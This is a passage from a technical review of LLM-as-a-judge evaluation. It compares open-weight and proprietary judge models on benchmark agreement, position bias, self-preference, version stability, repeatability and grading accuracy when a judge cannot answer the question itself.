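| Claude Haiku 4.5 | proprietary | Oct 2025 | 0.435 | 0.653 | 0.873 | 0.041 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | proprietary | May 2025 | 0.440 | 0.633 | 0.886 | 0.008 |
| GPT-5.4 | proprietary | Mar 2026 | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.879 | 0.083 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | proprietary | Mar 2025 | 0.447 | 0.603 | 0.830 | 0.002 |
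| GLM-5 | open | Feb 2026 | 0.442 | 0.596 | 0.838 | 0.052 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | proprietary | Apr 2025 | 0.437 | 0.578 | 0.817 | 0.125 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | open | Dec 2025 | 0.486 | 0.545 | 0.826 | 0.094 |
| GPT-4.1 | proprietary | Apr 2025 | 0.451 | 0.487 | 0.809 | 0.053 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | proprietary | Apr 2025 | 0.432 | 0.466 | 0.795 | 0.050 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | proprietary | Mar 2026 | 0.376 | 0.372 | 0.798 | 0.013 |
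| GPT-4o-mini | proprietary | Jul 2024 | 0.396 | 0.325 | 0.622 | 0.047 |
| GPT-4o | proprietary | May 2024 | 0.451 | 0.309 | 0.745 | 0.045 |
| Qwen 3 8B | open | Apr 2025 | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.616 | 0.192 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | open | Dec 2024 | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.769 | 0.057 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | open | Apr 2024 | 0.392 | 0.271 | 0.679 | 0.058 |

On MT-Bench, the judges' kappas are close together. The 13 proprietary judges average 0.447 and the eight open ones 0.440, and an open model, DeepSeek V3.2, came third. JudgeBench separates the judges much more, and its top three are all proprietary. Claude Opus 4.6 picked the correct response 95.6% of the time and Kimi K2.5, the best open judge, 86.4%, so Kimi made about three times as many errors. That difference is too large to be chance, even with only 350 pairs.

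Below the top three, whether a judge has open weights predicts little about how well it performs. The open-weight models Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.7 and GPT-oss 120B all beat GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on JudgeBench, and GPT-oss 120B matched Claude Opus 4.6 on RewardBench. Position bias doesn't track openness either, since the two most biased judges were the open-weight Qwen 3 8B and the proprietary Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under this prompt, all 21 judges showed negligible bias towards longer responses.

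A judge's age matters more than whether its weights are open. All four judges released in 2024 had JudgeBench kappas between 0.27 and 0.33, and of the 17 newer ones only the small Qwen 3 8B scored that low. Llama 3.3 70B's fall from fifth on MT-Bench to twentieth on JudgeBench is weak evidence against open models, because the proprietary GPT-4o also fell, from eighth to eighteenth. When the order of the responses changed, Llama 3.3 70B changed its verdict in 8% of MT-Bench pairs and 25% of JudgeBench pairs, which suggests that it was often guessing on JudgeBench.

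The JudgeBench scores probably understate what several of these models can do. Norman and colleagues turned off reasoning for GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, and limited Gemini 3.1 Pro to 128 reasoning tokens. This kept the judges comparable and stopped long reasoning from cutting off the verdict. But many JudgeBench pairs involve mathematics or code, where reasoning should help. They list no such restriction for MiniMax M2.7 or GPT-oss 120B, which may have helped those two models reach fifth and sixth place. The size of the gap between the best open and proprietary judges with reasoning on is therefore uncertain. Newer open models may also have narrowed it, since Kimi-K3 reached 93.5% on Cao and colleagues' smaller JudgeBench sample.

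### Why the MT-Bench kappas are so low

Norman and colleagues call the gap between percent agreement and kappa "kappa deflation", and attribute its size on MT-Bench to chance agreement among three evenly used labels (A, B and tie). The arithmetic doesn't support this. Gemini 3.1 Pro's percent agreement was 84.9%, and with chance agreement of one third that gives

κ = (0.849 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.77

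The reported kappa was 0.511. Correcting for chance should lower scores less with three evenly distributed labels than with two, but the average difference was about 39 points on MT-Bench, which has three labels, and only 10 on RewardBench, which has two.

Ties can account for most of the gap, because they count towards kappa but not the percentage. Suppose people call 20% of pairs a tie and divide the rest evenly between A and B, while the judge never calls a tie and agrees with them on 84.9% of the rest. The judge then matches people on 0.80 × 0.849 = 67.9% of all pairs. Chance agreement is 0.40 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 40%, so kappa is (0.679 − 0.40) / 0.60, or 0.47, which is within the range of the 21 judges. The 20% is an assumption, but any similar share produces a large drop.

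A judge's kappa on MT-Bench partly measures how it uses the tie option. Claude Sonnet 4 ranked sixth by percent agreement but thirteenth by kappa. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of advertising in chatbot responses, also reports that judges declared ties at very different rates, which changed both raw and chance-corrected agreement between them. On the MT-Bench pairs where people had a clear preference, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 were within 0.6 percentage points of the best judge. For applications without ties, these percentages are the relevant comparison, and they show no meaningful advantage for proprietary models.

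JudgeBench has no human ties, but something similar may have happened there. Gemini 3.1 Pro had higher percent agreement than Claude Opus 4.6 (96.4% against 95.6%) but a lower kappa, at 0.84. With two equally common labels, 96.4% agreement should give a kappa of 0.93. The figures would fit if the percentage also left out about 5% of all pairs because Gemini declared a tie or gave no readable verdict on them. It is therefore unclear which of the two ranks first, but both remain well ahead of the open judges.

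### Judges from the second half of 2026

Newer comparisons rarely test the best open judge against the best proprietary one. *PixelBench* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the strongest models of the autumn. Ten people with art backgrounds ranked 12 pieces of pixel art for each of 100 tasks, and three models graded every piece from 0 to 100.

| Judge | Weights | Tau with people, within a task | Rank correlation with people's leaderboard |
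|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | proprietary | 0.557 | 0.958 |
| Claude Opus 5 | proprietary | 0.498 | 0.825 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | open | 0.414 | 0.958 |

A tau of 0.557 means that about 78% of pairs are in the right order, and a tau of 0.414 means about 71% are. When Hong and colleagues compared each rater with the average of the other nine, GPT-6 Astra did better than three of the ten raters, Claude Opus 5 did better than one, and DeepSeek did better than none. But DeepSeek ranked the 12 competing models as well as GPT-6 Astra did.

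This is weak evidence about openness in general, because DeepSeek's Flash models are its smaller, cheaper line and the three judges ran at different levels of reasoning effort. Hong and colleagues also list DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as taking no image input, but don't explain how it judged pictures.

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) includes larger open models. On a set of about 250 items, GPT-5.5 made no errors with the basic design, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both open, made one each. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, also open, made seven, and the proprietary Claude Sonnet 5 made eight. The items were too easy to separate the best judges, but the open models did about as well as the proprietary ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro was more sensitive than GPT-5.5 to the design of the evaluation. In the version labelled "long", it made 44 errors and GPT-5.5 made five.

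Much older open models can still compete with proprietary ones on particular tasks. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark of harmful behaviours that can emerge after fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-70B had an average kappa of 0.59 with human labels, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini had 0.60. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) tested judges on checking translations from English into a formal logic. Llama-3.3-70B did best, with a kappa of 0.59, ahead of DeepSeek-V3.2 (0.46) and GPT-4.1 (0.44). The newest proprietary models did worst because they rejected too many translations that people accepted. Llama-3.3-70B had scored close to chance on JudgeBench, so a judge that does poorly on a hard public test can still do well on a particular task.

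Proprietary judges also differ widely. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026), two authors graded 73 claims from 1 to 5. Agreement with one of them, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.68 for GPT-5, 0.41 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 0.11 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The last two scored lower mostly because they graded too generously. Choosing the wrong proprietary judge there would have lowered agreement by far more than the usual gap between open and proprietary models.

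*OSReward* (2026) tested 27 judges on records of AI agents operating computers. Proprietary judges scored higher on average, mainly because small open models lowered the open average. The leading open judges were close behind the proprietary ones. This fits most of the other results, so an average over all open models understates what a well-chosen one can do.

### Preference for a judge's own family

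A judge may favour text that it or a related model wrote. Both proprietary and open-weight judges carry this risk. A company may build its product on a GPT model and judge it with another GPT model, and a researcher may fine-tune a Qwen model and judge the result with a larger Qwen model.

This preference is hard to measure because if Claude gives Claude's answers the highest marks, they may be the best. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews attempts to separate bias from quality, for example by using tasks with verifiable answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, instead compared the rank each answer got from the model that wrote it with the rank it got from outside judges. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did. Judges also favoured other answers from their own model family by about the same amount.

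Hiding the names of the models that wrote the answers did not weaken the preference, which was about 8% weaker when judges saw the names. Removing the grading rubric did not weaken it either. The most likely explanation is that a judge favours answers similar to those it would generate, whether or not it can identify which model wrote them.

Other studies found little or no such preference. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, reports scores from three judges. As a simple check, the table shows how much higher two of them scored each model than the third, GPT-5.6, did.

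| Model under test | Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge | Claude Opus 5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.026 | +0.080 |
| GPT-6 Astra | +0.065 | +0.108 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | +0.048 | +0.061 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.022 | +0.079 |

Claude Opus 5 was a more lenient judge than GPT-5.6 but did not favour itself. It scored itself 0.080 higher than GPT-5.6 did, but it also scored DeepSeek-V4-Pro 0.079 higher and GPT-6 Astra 0.108 higher. In *PixelBench*, the DeepSeek judge ranked three DeepSeek models seventh, tenth and eleventh, the same places people gave them. GPT-5.4 gave its own logic translations 0.634, while Llama-3.3-70B gave them 0.856.

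*ComplexIF* (2026), a test of following many instructions at once, found that the open-weight judge GPT-oss 120B ranked itself two places higher than the proprietary judges Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 did. The three judges otherwise ranked the 14 models almost identically. Models with close scores often swapped places, so a two-place difference may not indicate much bias.

The effect is real in some settings and hard to predict. It matters most when the systems being compared have similar scores and only one comes from the judge's model family. The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a family that isn't being tested. If that isn't possible, a second judge from another family can grade the same outputs, and a check like the one above shows whether either judge gives models from its own family an unusual advantage.

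### Fixed versions and repeatable results

The owner of a proprietary model can change or withdraw it. Bavaresco and colleagues warn that retraining or retiring a model could make later comparisons invalid or impossible, and Norman and colleagues note that providers sometimes update a model without announcing it. Some services offer dated versions, but *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) cautions that these may not fully reveal which version answered a request.

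Changing the judge can alter the results considerably. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a study of AI-generated research questions in astronomy, judged the same items with three OpenAI models. When the models labeled what became of each question, the kappa was 0.34 between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o and 0.20 between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same label to 87 of the 90 items. None of the models reversed the study's conclusions about which systems were better, but a project that changed judges halfway could not have compared its earlier and later scores.

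A newer model may also agree less with human raters on a particular task. In *EJAI* (2026), a study of a tool for questions about data centres and environmental justice, GPT-6 Astra was stricter than GPT-4o. Of the 18 claims in the human-labelled sample that only GPT-6 Astra rejected, both human raters had accepted 15. Eleven of those repeated the same issue, so the result shows one difference in standards more than a general weakness. That difference would still have lowered scores for anyone who upgraded the judge without noticing it.

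Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can keep using the same version for years, so starting with an open judge avoids having to switch later. Farzi and Dietz see open weights as a fallback that would keep UMBRELA usable if GPT-4o became unavailable. But a replacement judge makes different errors, and switching from GPT-4o to Llama-3.3-70B would have lowered kappa by about a quarter.

Fixed weights don't guarantee identical verdicts, though. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had judges grade the same summaries twice, with the same prompt and a temperature (the setting that controls randomness) of 0. The table shows how often the two grades matched.

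| Judge | Weights | Same grade both times |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | open | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | proprietary | 90.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | proprietary | 86.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | open | 80.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | proprietary | 79.6% |
| GPT-oss 120B | open | 78.2% |

Open-weight and proprietary models both appear among the best and worst judges. Even with the same weights, a judge can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. One likely cause is that a GPU may add the same numbers in a different order depending on what else it is processing. The resulting rounding differences can change a word and everything after it. An exact record therefore needs more than the weights. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* logs the serving software, the quantization (how many bits store each parameter), the prompts and the raw verdicts. Publishing the raw verdicts lets others check the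 analysis even if they can't reproduce every answer.

Repeatability also doesn't prove quality, as *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) stresses in a study of local judges. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in Norman and colleagues' test but had the worst position bias. When Kim and colleagues reversed the grading scale so that 1 meant excellent, Gemma-4-31B's grades, once converted back, matched its original ones only 80.8% of the time, because its consistency had come partly from favouring certain numbers.

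### Confidential data, token probabilities and licences

Hospitals, law firms and government departments may have to use an open-weight judge, run on their own machines, because they hold text that they cannot send to an outside company. Norman and colleagues accessed their open judges through Fireworks, a hosting company, and Farzi and Dietz used another host for their larger ones. Hosting avoids the need to buy hardware, but the text still leaves the organisation, and the host can change the software or the quantization. Some proprietary providers offer contracts that limit how they store and use data, which may be enough for less sensitive material.

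Local use also gives access to token probabilities. Before a model writes a grade, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose a judge gives a 50% probability to a grade of 4, 40% to 3 and 10% to 5. It will usually print 4, but its average grade is

0.50 × 4 + 0.40 × 3 + 0.10 × 5 = 3.7

For another response, the probabilities might be 60% for 4 and 40% for 5. The judge would again print 4, but the average is 4.4. The probabilities separate two responses that would otherwise tie, without extra calls. The Llama judge in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* computes its grades this way. Some proprietary services return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, but most providers in Norman and colleagues' study returned none. The benefit is smaller for a judge that reasons before grading, because by then one grade usually has nearly all the probability.

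Researchers can also examine and alter an open-weight judge's internal calculations. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) located internal directions associated with position and length bias and switched them off. Most users will not do this themselves, but they could use a judge that someone else has corrected. An organisation can also train an open-weight judge further on its own labels, without depending on a provider to offer training for that model.

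Open-weight models come with licences that can restrict their use. The Apache 2.0 and MIT licences allow almost any use, including commercial use, but Cohere released Command R+ for non-commercial use only, and Meta's Llama licences require the largest companies to request separate permission. Proprietary services commonly forbid customers to use outputs to develop competing models, so their terms are worth checking before collecting verdicts that will later serve as training data.

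### When a proprietary judge is the better choice

The best reason to choose a proprietary judge is accuracy on difficult material. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro led every open model on JudgeBench by a wide margin, and GPT-6 Astra was the best of the three judges in *PixelBench*. Proprietary models also did better in the alternative annotator test, which asks whether a judge can replace a human annotator. However, open models took the top places in Han and colleagues' test of grading against reference answers. A leading proprietary model is still worth considering for judging hard derivations or code if the data can be sent to an outside provider.

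Proprietary judges are also more convenient. They don't require the user to have GPUs or serving software, so a small team can start the same day. For a few thousand judgments, the staff time needed to set up a local model may cost more than it saves in fees. Users can upgrade a proprietary judge by changing a model name, although they need to check each new model against human labels. OpenAI's main models improved from a JudgeBench kappa of 0.309 for GPT-4o to 0.487 for GPT-4.1 and 0.606 for GPT-5.4.

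Several strong proprietary judges may agree with people about equally well, so the choice between them can depend on the kind of errors they make. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three judges on 341 rubric items that attorneys had marked. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, at 0.726, and GPT-5.4 had 0.715. Drozdov and colleagues chose GPT-5.4 because it passed 66.3% of items, close to the attorneys' 67.7%, whereas Gemini passed 61.0%.

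A recent open judge is little or no less accurate than a proprietary one for judging ordinary preferences or ranking systems that differ clearly, and it is easier to keep unchanged. A project that will run for years can use an open judge for all its routine judging and, where confidentiality allows, also send a small sample to a proprietary model from another family. If the two begin to disagree more often, people can label the disputed items to find out which judge is wrong.

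## When the judge has to know the answer itself

A judge that checks correctness without a reference answer has to solve at least part of the problem itself. Suppose a question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). Two responses work through the standard formula, but one gets 3 and the other gets 0. Both are fluent and well laid out, so the judge can only tell which is right by calculating the area or finding the sign error.

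The question comes from MT-Bench, and GPT-4's reference answer to it was 0. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked the references GPT-4 had written for the benchmark's 40 mathematics and reasoning questions and found 15 of them wrong or inconsistent. If a judge's own answer for the area is 0, it will fail the right response and pass the wrong one, however carefully it follows its instructions.

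### Solving and judging the same problems

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) designed *JudgeBench* around this difficulty. They took questions with known answers from college-level exams, logic puzzles, and mathematics and coding contests, and had GPT-4o answer each one several times. For each question that GPT-4o got right on some attempts and wrong on others, they paired a right response with a wrong one. Because the same model wrote both responses, their style offers few clues about which is right.

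Each judge evaluated all 350 pairs in both orders and got credit for a pair only if it picked the right response both times. A judge that picked at random each time would therefore score about 25%, and one that always picked the first response would score zero.

Tan and colleagues also had four of the judges solve the problems themselves. Each cell below shows the percentage of problems the model solved, then the percentage of pairs it judged correctly.

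| Model | All 350 | Knowledge (154) | Reasoning (98) | Mathematics (56) | Coding (42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65, 64 | 61, 62 | 62, 66 | 61, 66 | 88, 64 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 58, 57 | 48, 56 | 63, 54 | 68, 70 | 67, 50 |
| GPT-4o | 55, 57 | 49, 51 | 53, 54 | 59, 75 | 74, 60 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40, 47 | 33, 49 | 43, 43 | 38, 64 | 64, 26 |

(The paper's own table seems to have Llama's solving scores for reasoning and mathematics the wrong way round, since they fit the number of problems and the overall score only when swapped. The figures above swap them back.)

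For three of the four models, the overall judging and solving scores are within 2 points of each other. Four models are too few to establish a correlation, and GPT-4o's solving score was bound to be near the middle because of how Tan and colleagues chose the questions. But the close match is still informative, because judging should be easier than solving. If GPT-4o judged correctly whenever it could solve the problem and guessed otherwise, its judging score would exceed its solving score by about a quarter of the 45% it couldn't solve, or 11 points, but the actual difference was 2 points. Either the responses misled it on problems it could solve, or it did worse than guessing on the rest, perhaps because it made the same mistakes as the wrong responses.

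Results on a second set of pairs, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, suggest that a judge does worse when it shares the writer's mistakes. Claude's accuracy as a judge fell from 64% on GPT-4o's pairs to 45% on its own. The new pairs were somewhat harder for all the judges, but GPT-4o's accuracy fell by only 3 points.

Coding is the exception, because all four models solved more coding problems than they judged correctly, by 14 to 38 points. Tan and colleagues conclude that code is harder to evaluate than to write. One plausible reason is that a programmer can choose a familiar method, whereas a judge has to trace someone else's and find a fault that may affect only a few inputs. Running the programs against tests is usually a better way to grade them than using an LLM judge. In mathematics, the models did better as judges than as solvers, although Llama judged only one more problem correctly than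 it solved.

The scores are now out of date. In 2024 the best general-purpose model reached 64%, and OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, reached 75%. The best judges in Norman and colleagues' 2026 test picked the right response more than 95% of the time, so they can probably solve most of the problems themselves.

### Questions the judge gets wrong

Matching averages don't prove that a judge fails on the same questions it can't answer. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) checked each question separately. They had 11 judges answer questions from several datasets, then mark three weaker models' answers as correct or incorrect without a reference answer. The datasets included GSM8K (school-level arithmetic word problems), MMLU-Pro (college-level multiple-choice questions) and MT-Bench writing, where a "right answer" presumably means choosing the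 response that people preferred.

The table shows F1 scores for five of the judges, first on questions the judge had answered correctly and then on questions it had answered incorrectly. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of answers marked correct that were correct) and recall (the share of correct answers that were marked correct).

| Judge | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | MT-Bench writing |
|---|---|---|---|
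| Llama 3.1 405B | 97, 0 | 89, 33 | 94, 9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 98, 0 | 91, 35 | 91, 28 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 97, 91 | 89, 35 | 92, 17 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98, 71 | 89, 44 | 89, 38 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97, 47 | 86, 55 | 85, 50 |
| Average gap, all 11 judges | 53 | 48 | 59 |

These gaps exaggerate the effect. On GSM8K, the strongest judges got only a few of the 100 questions wrong, so their scores of zero are based on a handful of answers. The weaker models also usually miss the questions a judge gets wrong, so few of the answers it has to grade on those questions are correct, and that alone lowers F1.

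Suppose a judge always passes 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. If 80 of 100 answers are right, it passes 72 right and 8 wrong answers, and its F1 is 90. If only 20 are right, it passes 18 right and 32 wrong answers, and its F1 is 51. The score falls by 39 points even though the judge has not changed.

Lin and colleagues therefore measured the correlation between a judge answering a question correctly and grading an answer to it correctly, controlling for whether the graded answer was right. The correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset, and never above 0.5. They conclude that judging ability is largely independent of answering ability.

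That conclusion goes too far, because correlations between two yes-or-no outcomes are often small even when the effect is large. If a judge could answer 70% of the questions, and graded with 90% accuracy on those and 70% on the rest, the correlation between answering correctly and grading correctly would be only 0.25, though most users would care a great deal about the 20-point difference in accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, which had by far the most questions, the correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.29.

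Krumdick and colleagues provide cleaner evidence. They had analysts with finance degrees mark 1,200 responses from six models, mostly to questions about business and finance. From these they made 604 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect response, so the mix of labels was always the same. Five of the models then judged the pairs without a reference, with the judge's own answer as the reference, and with a human-written reference. In each cell, the first kappa is for questions the judge had answered correctly and the second is for those it had got wrong.

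| Judge | No reference | Own answer | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.51, 0.28 | 0.78, 0.14 | 0.86, 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.48, 0.27 | 0.74, 0.19 | 0.91, 0.80 |
| Phi 4 (14B) | 0.60, 0.22 | 0.83, 0.13 | 0.83, 0.65 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.34, 0.10 | 0.45, 0.08 | 0.65, 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.12, 0.16 | 0.45, 0.09 | 0.53, 0.52 |

Without a reference, four of the five judges agreed less with people on questions they had got wrong. When GPT-4o was given a human reference, its kappa on these questions rose from 0.28 to 0.80, close to its 0.86 on the other questions. This suggests that its agreement had been low mostly because it lacked the answer, not because the questions were harder to grade. The intervals are wide (about 0.15 either way for the 0.28), but the pattern is similar for Llama and Phi 4.

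The middle column shows that these judges, like GPT-4 on MT-Bench's mathematics questions, often misjudged answers to questions they could answer correctly themselves. On those questions, all five judges did much better when they were given their own answer, and Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.12 to 0.45. On questions they couldn't answer, seeing their own wrong answer usually made their judgments worse. The overall average hides this decline, because GPT-4o's kappa across all questions still rose from 0.47 to 0.64.

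A small judge with the answer can beat a large one without it. When grading single responses, Qwen2.5-7B with human references had a kappa of 0.63, compared with 0.48 for GPT-4o without references and 0.52 for GPT-4o with its own answers as references. On pairs, Qwen scored 0.56, which was higher than GPT-4o without references but not higher than GPT-4o with its own answers. However, Lee (2026) found that a judge may override a reference that conflicts with its own answer.

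### Why judges pass wrong answers

When an LLM judge doesn't know the answer, it tends to give wrong answers too much credit. Kranti and Vajjala (2026) found this in tests across three languages, reported in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*. Adding a reference answer reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and the new verdicts generally agreed with human labels where those were available.

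Lin and colleagues' judges also marked too many answers as correct, by 11 to 22 percentage points on MMLU-Pro and by 1 to 7 on GSM8K, where they could answer nearly all the questions correctly themselves. Grades on a scale have a similar problem. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 judges rated responses to 5,000 prompts, and their ratings bunched near the top when they had no reference.

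The likely reason is that a judge passes a response unless it finds something wrong. Language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so a judge that lacks the relevant fact has no reason to fail a wrong one. The problem is worse if the judge shares the mistake. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges passed wrong answers more often when they had written those answers themselves, and that human-written reference answers narrowed the difference.

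Users can make a lenient judge stricter, but strictness causes its own problems when the judge's knowledge is uneven. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) used judges to train small models to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know". The model being trained earned 1 point for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected and half a point for "I don't know". At its normal setting, a Qwen3.5-9B judge accepted 70% to 80% of the answers, many of them wrong, so the model learned to answer everything. Yue and Vance then made the judge stricter until it accepted only 35%.

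Llama-3.1-8B correctly named the capital of a former state, such as the Roman Republic, in 12 of the 750 training questions. The stricter judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, on questions outside the training set, Llama refused to give 98% of the former-state capitals it could name before training. It still answered questions about present-day capitals. The knowledge was still there, since Llama gave the right answer for 94% of the refused capitals when Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know".

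The judge had some knowledge of the answers. It gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being correct, but at the strict setting it accepted only answers it rated above 98%. A slight doubt about one kind of question therefore led it to reject almost all the answers to such questions. To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance repeated the training with a more lenient set of verdicts and changed only the 12 in question. Llama refused to answer 5% of the questions about capitals of former states when all 12 were accepted and 90% when all 12 were rejected.

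Llama lost none of the capitals when the judge was better informed, whether that was Claude Sonnet 5.5 without a reference answer or the same Qwen judge with one. A majority vote of five similar-sized judges didn't help, because they were uncertain about the same answers. The experiment covers short factual questions and small models, so the effect may be weaker elsewhere. The loss is easy to miss because Llama's accuracy and overall refusal rate looked much the same as after training with random rejections at the same rate. Yue and Vance recommend checking a judge before training by counting how many right answers it rejects for each kind of question. The same count is useful in ordinary evaluation, where such a judge would make a model look weak on questions it answers correctly.

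### Missing facts and weak reasoning

A judge may get a question wrong because it lacks a fact or because it can't carry out the reasoning. Two comparisons in the JudgeBench results help separate these causes. One varies a model's size, and the other varies how much a reasoning model (OpenAI's o3-mini) thinks before its verdict.

| Change | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
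| Llama 3.1, from 8B to 405B | 38% to 56% | 46% to 54% | 45% to 70% | 33% to 50% |
| o3-mini, from low to high effort | 63% to 68% | 69% to 90% | 84% to 88% | 83% to 100% |

More thinking gave o3-mini 20 more correct verdicts on the 98 reasoning pairs, but only 7 more on the 154 knowledge pairs, a gain that could be chance. This makes sense, since a model can't deduce an arbitrary fact it never learned. Larger Llama models improved more on knowledge than on reasoning, which fits Li's finding that factual recall grows with size. They also improved a good deal in mathematics, so size does more than improve factual recall. The categories overlap, because the knowledge questions include physics and chemistry problems that require calculation.

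Retrieval (looking up relevant text and putting it in the prompt) can supply facts without a larger model. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) describes FactForm, a trivia grader that uses retrieval when an answer doesn't match the reference list, because such lists are often incomplete. A model writes up to three Wikipedia searches from the question alone, so the answer being graded can't influence what it finds. It then condenses the results into a short note, which FactForm reuses for every answer to that question.

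Feng and colleagues tested FactForm on 400 answers that people had checked. They measured balanced error, the average of the credit wrongly given to incorrect answers and the credit wrongly withheld from correct ones. The notes reduced FactForm's balanced error from 0.087 to 0.077. The notes also reduced the balanced error of ordinary judges that had only the reference list, by 0.017 to 0.019.

The gains are modest, probably because the judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, could already answer many of the questions. They came entirely from right answers, from which FactForm withheld 8.2% of the credit, down from 11.5%. The credit it gave to wrong answers rose slightly, from about 6% to 7%. A loosely worded note can seem to support a wrong answer, and Wikipedia may have nothing useful on an obscure topic. FactForm, which grades each answer twice, also cost about four times as much per answer as a judge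 with only the references ($0.0034 against $0.0008).

Supplying text helps far more when the judge couldn't have learned the facts in training. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that was asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house and replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't give the cost. A judge given only this reply found no error in three attempts. When the judge was also given the passages, it identified one that quoted $100 to $300 per square foot.

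Kumar and colleagues then compared three judges, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, on checking whether claims match a source document. Balanced accuracy, for which guessing scores 0.5, rose from between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source to between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Even the worst judge with the source beat the best judge without it. The test favours supplying the source, because no judge could know what an unseen document contains, but many real evaluations are like this. A company checking a support bot against its refund policy should give the judge the policy before paying for a larger model.

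With only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judge found 98% as many errors as it did with the full text. Supplying the wrong text is worse than supplying none, since a plausible but incorrect document of the same length raised the number of false complaints per error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9.

For tasks that depend on interpretation, such as legal analysis, a judge needs to follow the argument as well as know the facts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), three models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. They scored 70 to 74 points on the multiple-choice section, but their work disappointed the examiners even on formulaic questions of statutory interpretation. When another language model graded the work, its marks differed substantially from the examiners'.

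### Have the judge answer the questions first

An evaluator who plans to use a judge without reference answers can start by having it answer a sample of the questions. About 200 questions are enough for a first look, if they cover every kind of question in the evaluation and a person has checked the answers. The judge should answer with the same reasoning settings it will use for grading, and with no other response in the prompt. If it gets 80% right, the margin of error is about 6 points either way. For a category with only 50 questions, the margin is about 11 points, but a serious gap would still show.

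The next step is to have the judge grade right and wrong responses to the same questions, without references. One can then measure what share of the right responses it accepts and what share of the wrong ones, separately for questions it answered correctly and questions it got wrong. Unlike F1, these rates don't depend on the mix of right and wrong responses.

The overall solving score can make a judge look more reliable than it is, because wrong responses tend to cluster on questions the judge can't answer either. Suppose a judge answers 80% of the questions correctly. It accepts 10% of wrong responses to those questions and 60% of wrong responses to the rest. If the model under test gives 50 wrong responses, 30 of them to questions the judge got wrong, the judge accepts 18 of those 30 and 2 of the other 20, or 40% overall.

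The questions the judge got wrong can also show which remedy to try. If it answers them correctly when the prompt includes a relevant passage, it lacked facts, and retrieval or a larger model may help. If it answers them correctly only with more reasoning effort, the extra reasoning is probably worth the time. If neither works, those questions need reference answers or human graders.

A judge that answers nearly everything correctly may still grade better if it writes its own answer before seeing the response. On MMLU-Pro, Lin and colleagues found that using the judge's own answers as references improved grading once the judge could answer more than half of the questions, though they expect that threshold to vary between datasets. Krumdick and colleagues' results show that even above the threshold, the method can make grading worse on the questions the judge gets wrong.

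Anyone without labelled data can test a judge on the *No Free Labels* responses, which are public and come with human verdicts. Most of them concern business and finance, so a good result is only weak evidence that the judge will do well in medicine or law. If a model answers one's own questions poorly, that is a strong reason to reject it as a judge. Answering them well is not enough to accept it, especially for code, where all four models in the JudgeBench comparison solved problems they could not reliably judge.

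## Giving the judge a reference answer, and when it overrides it

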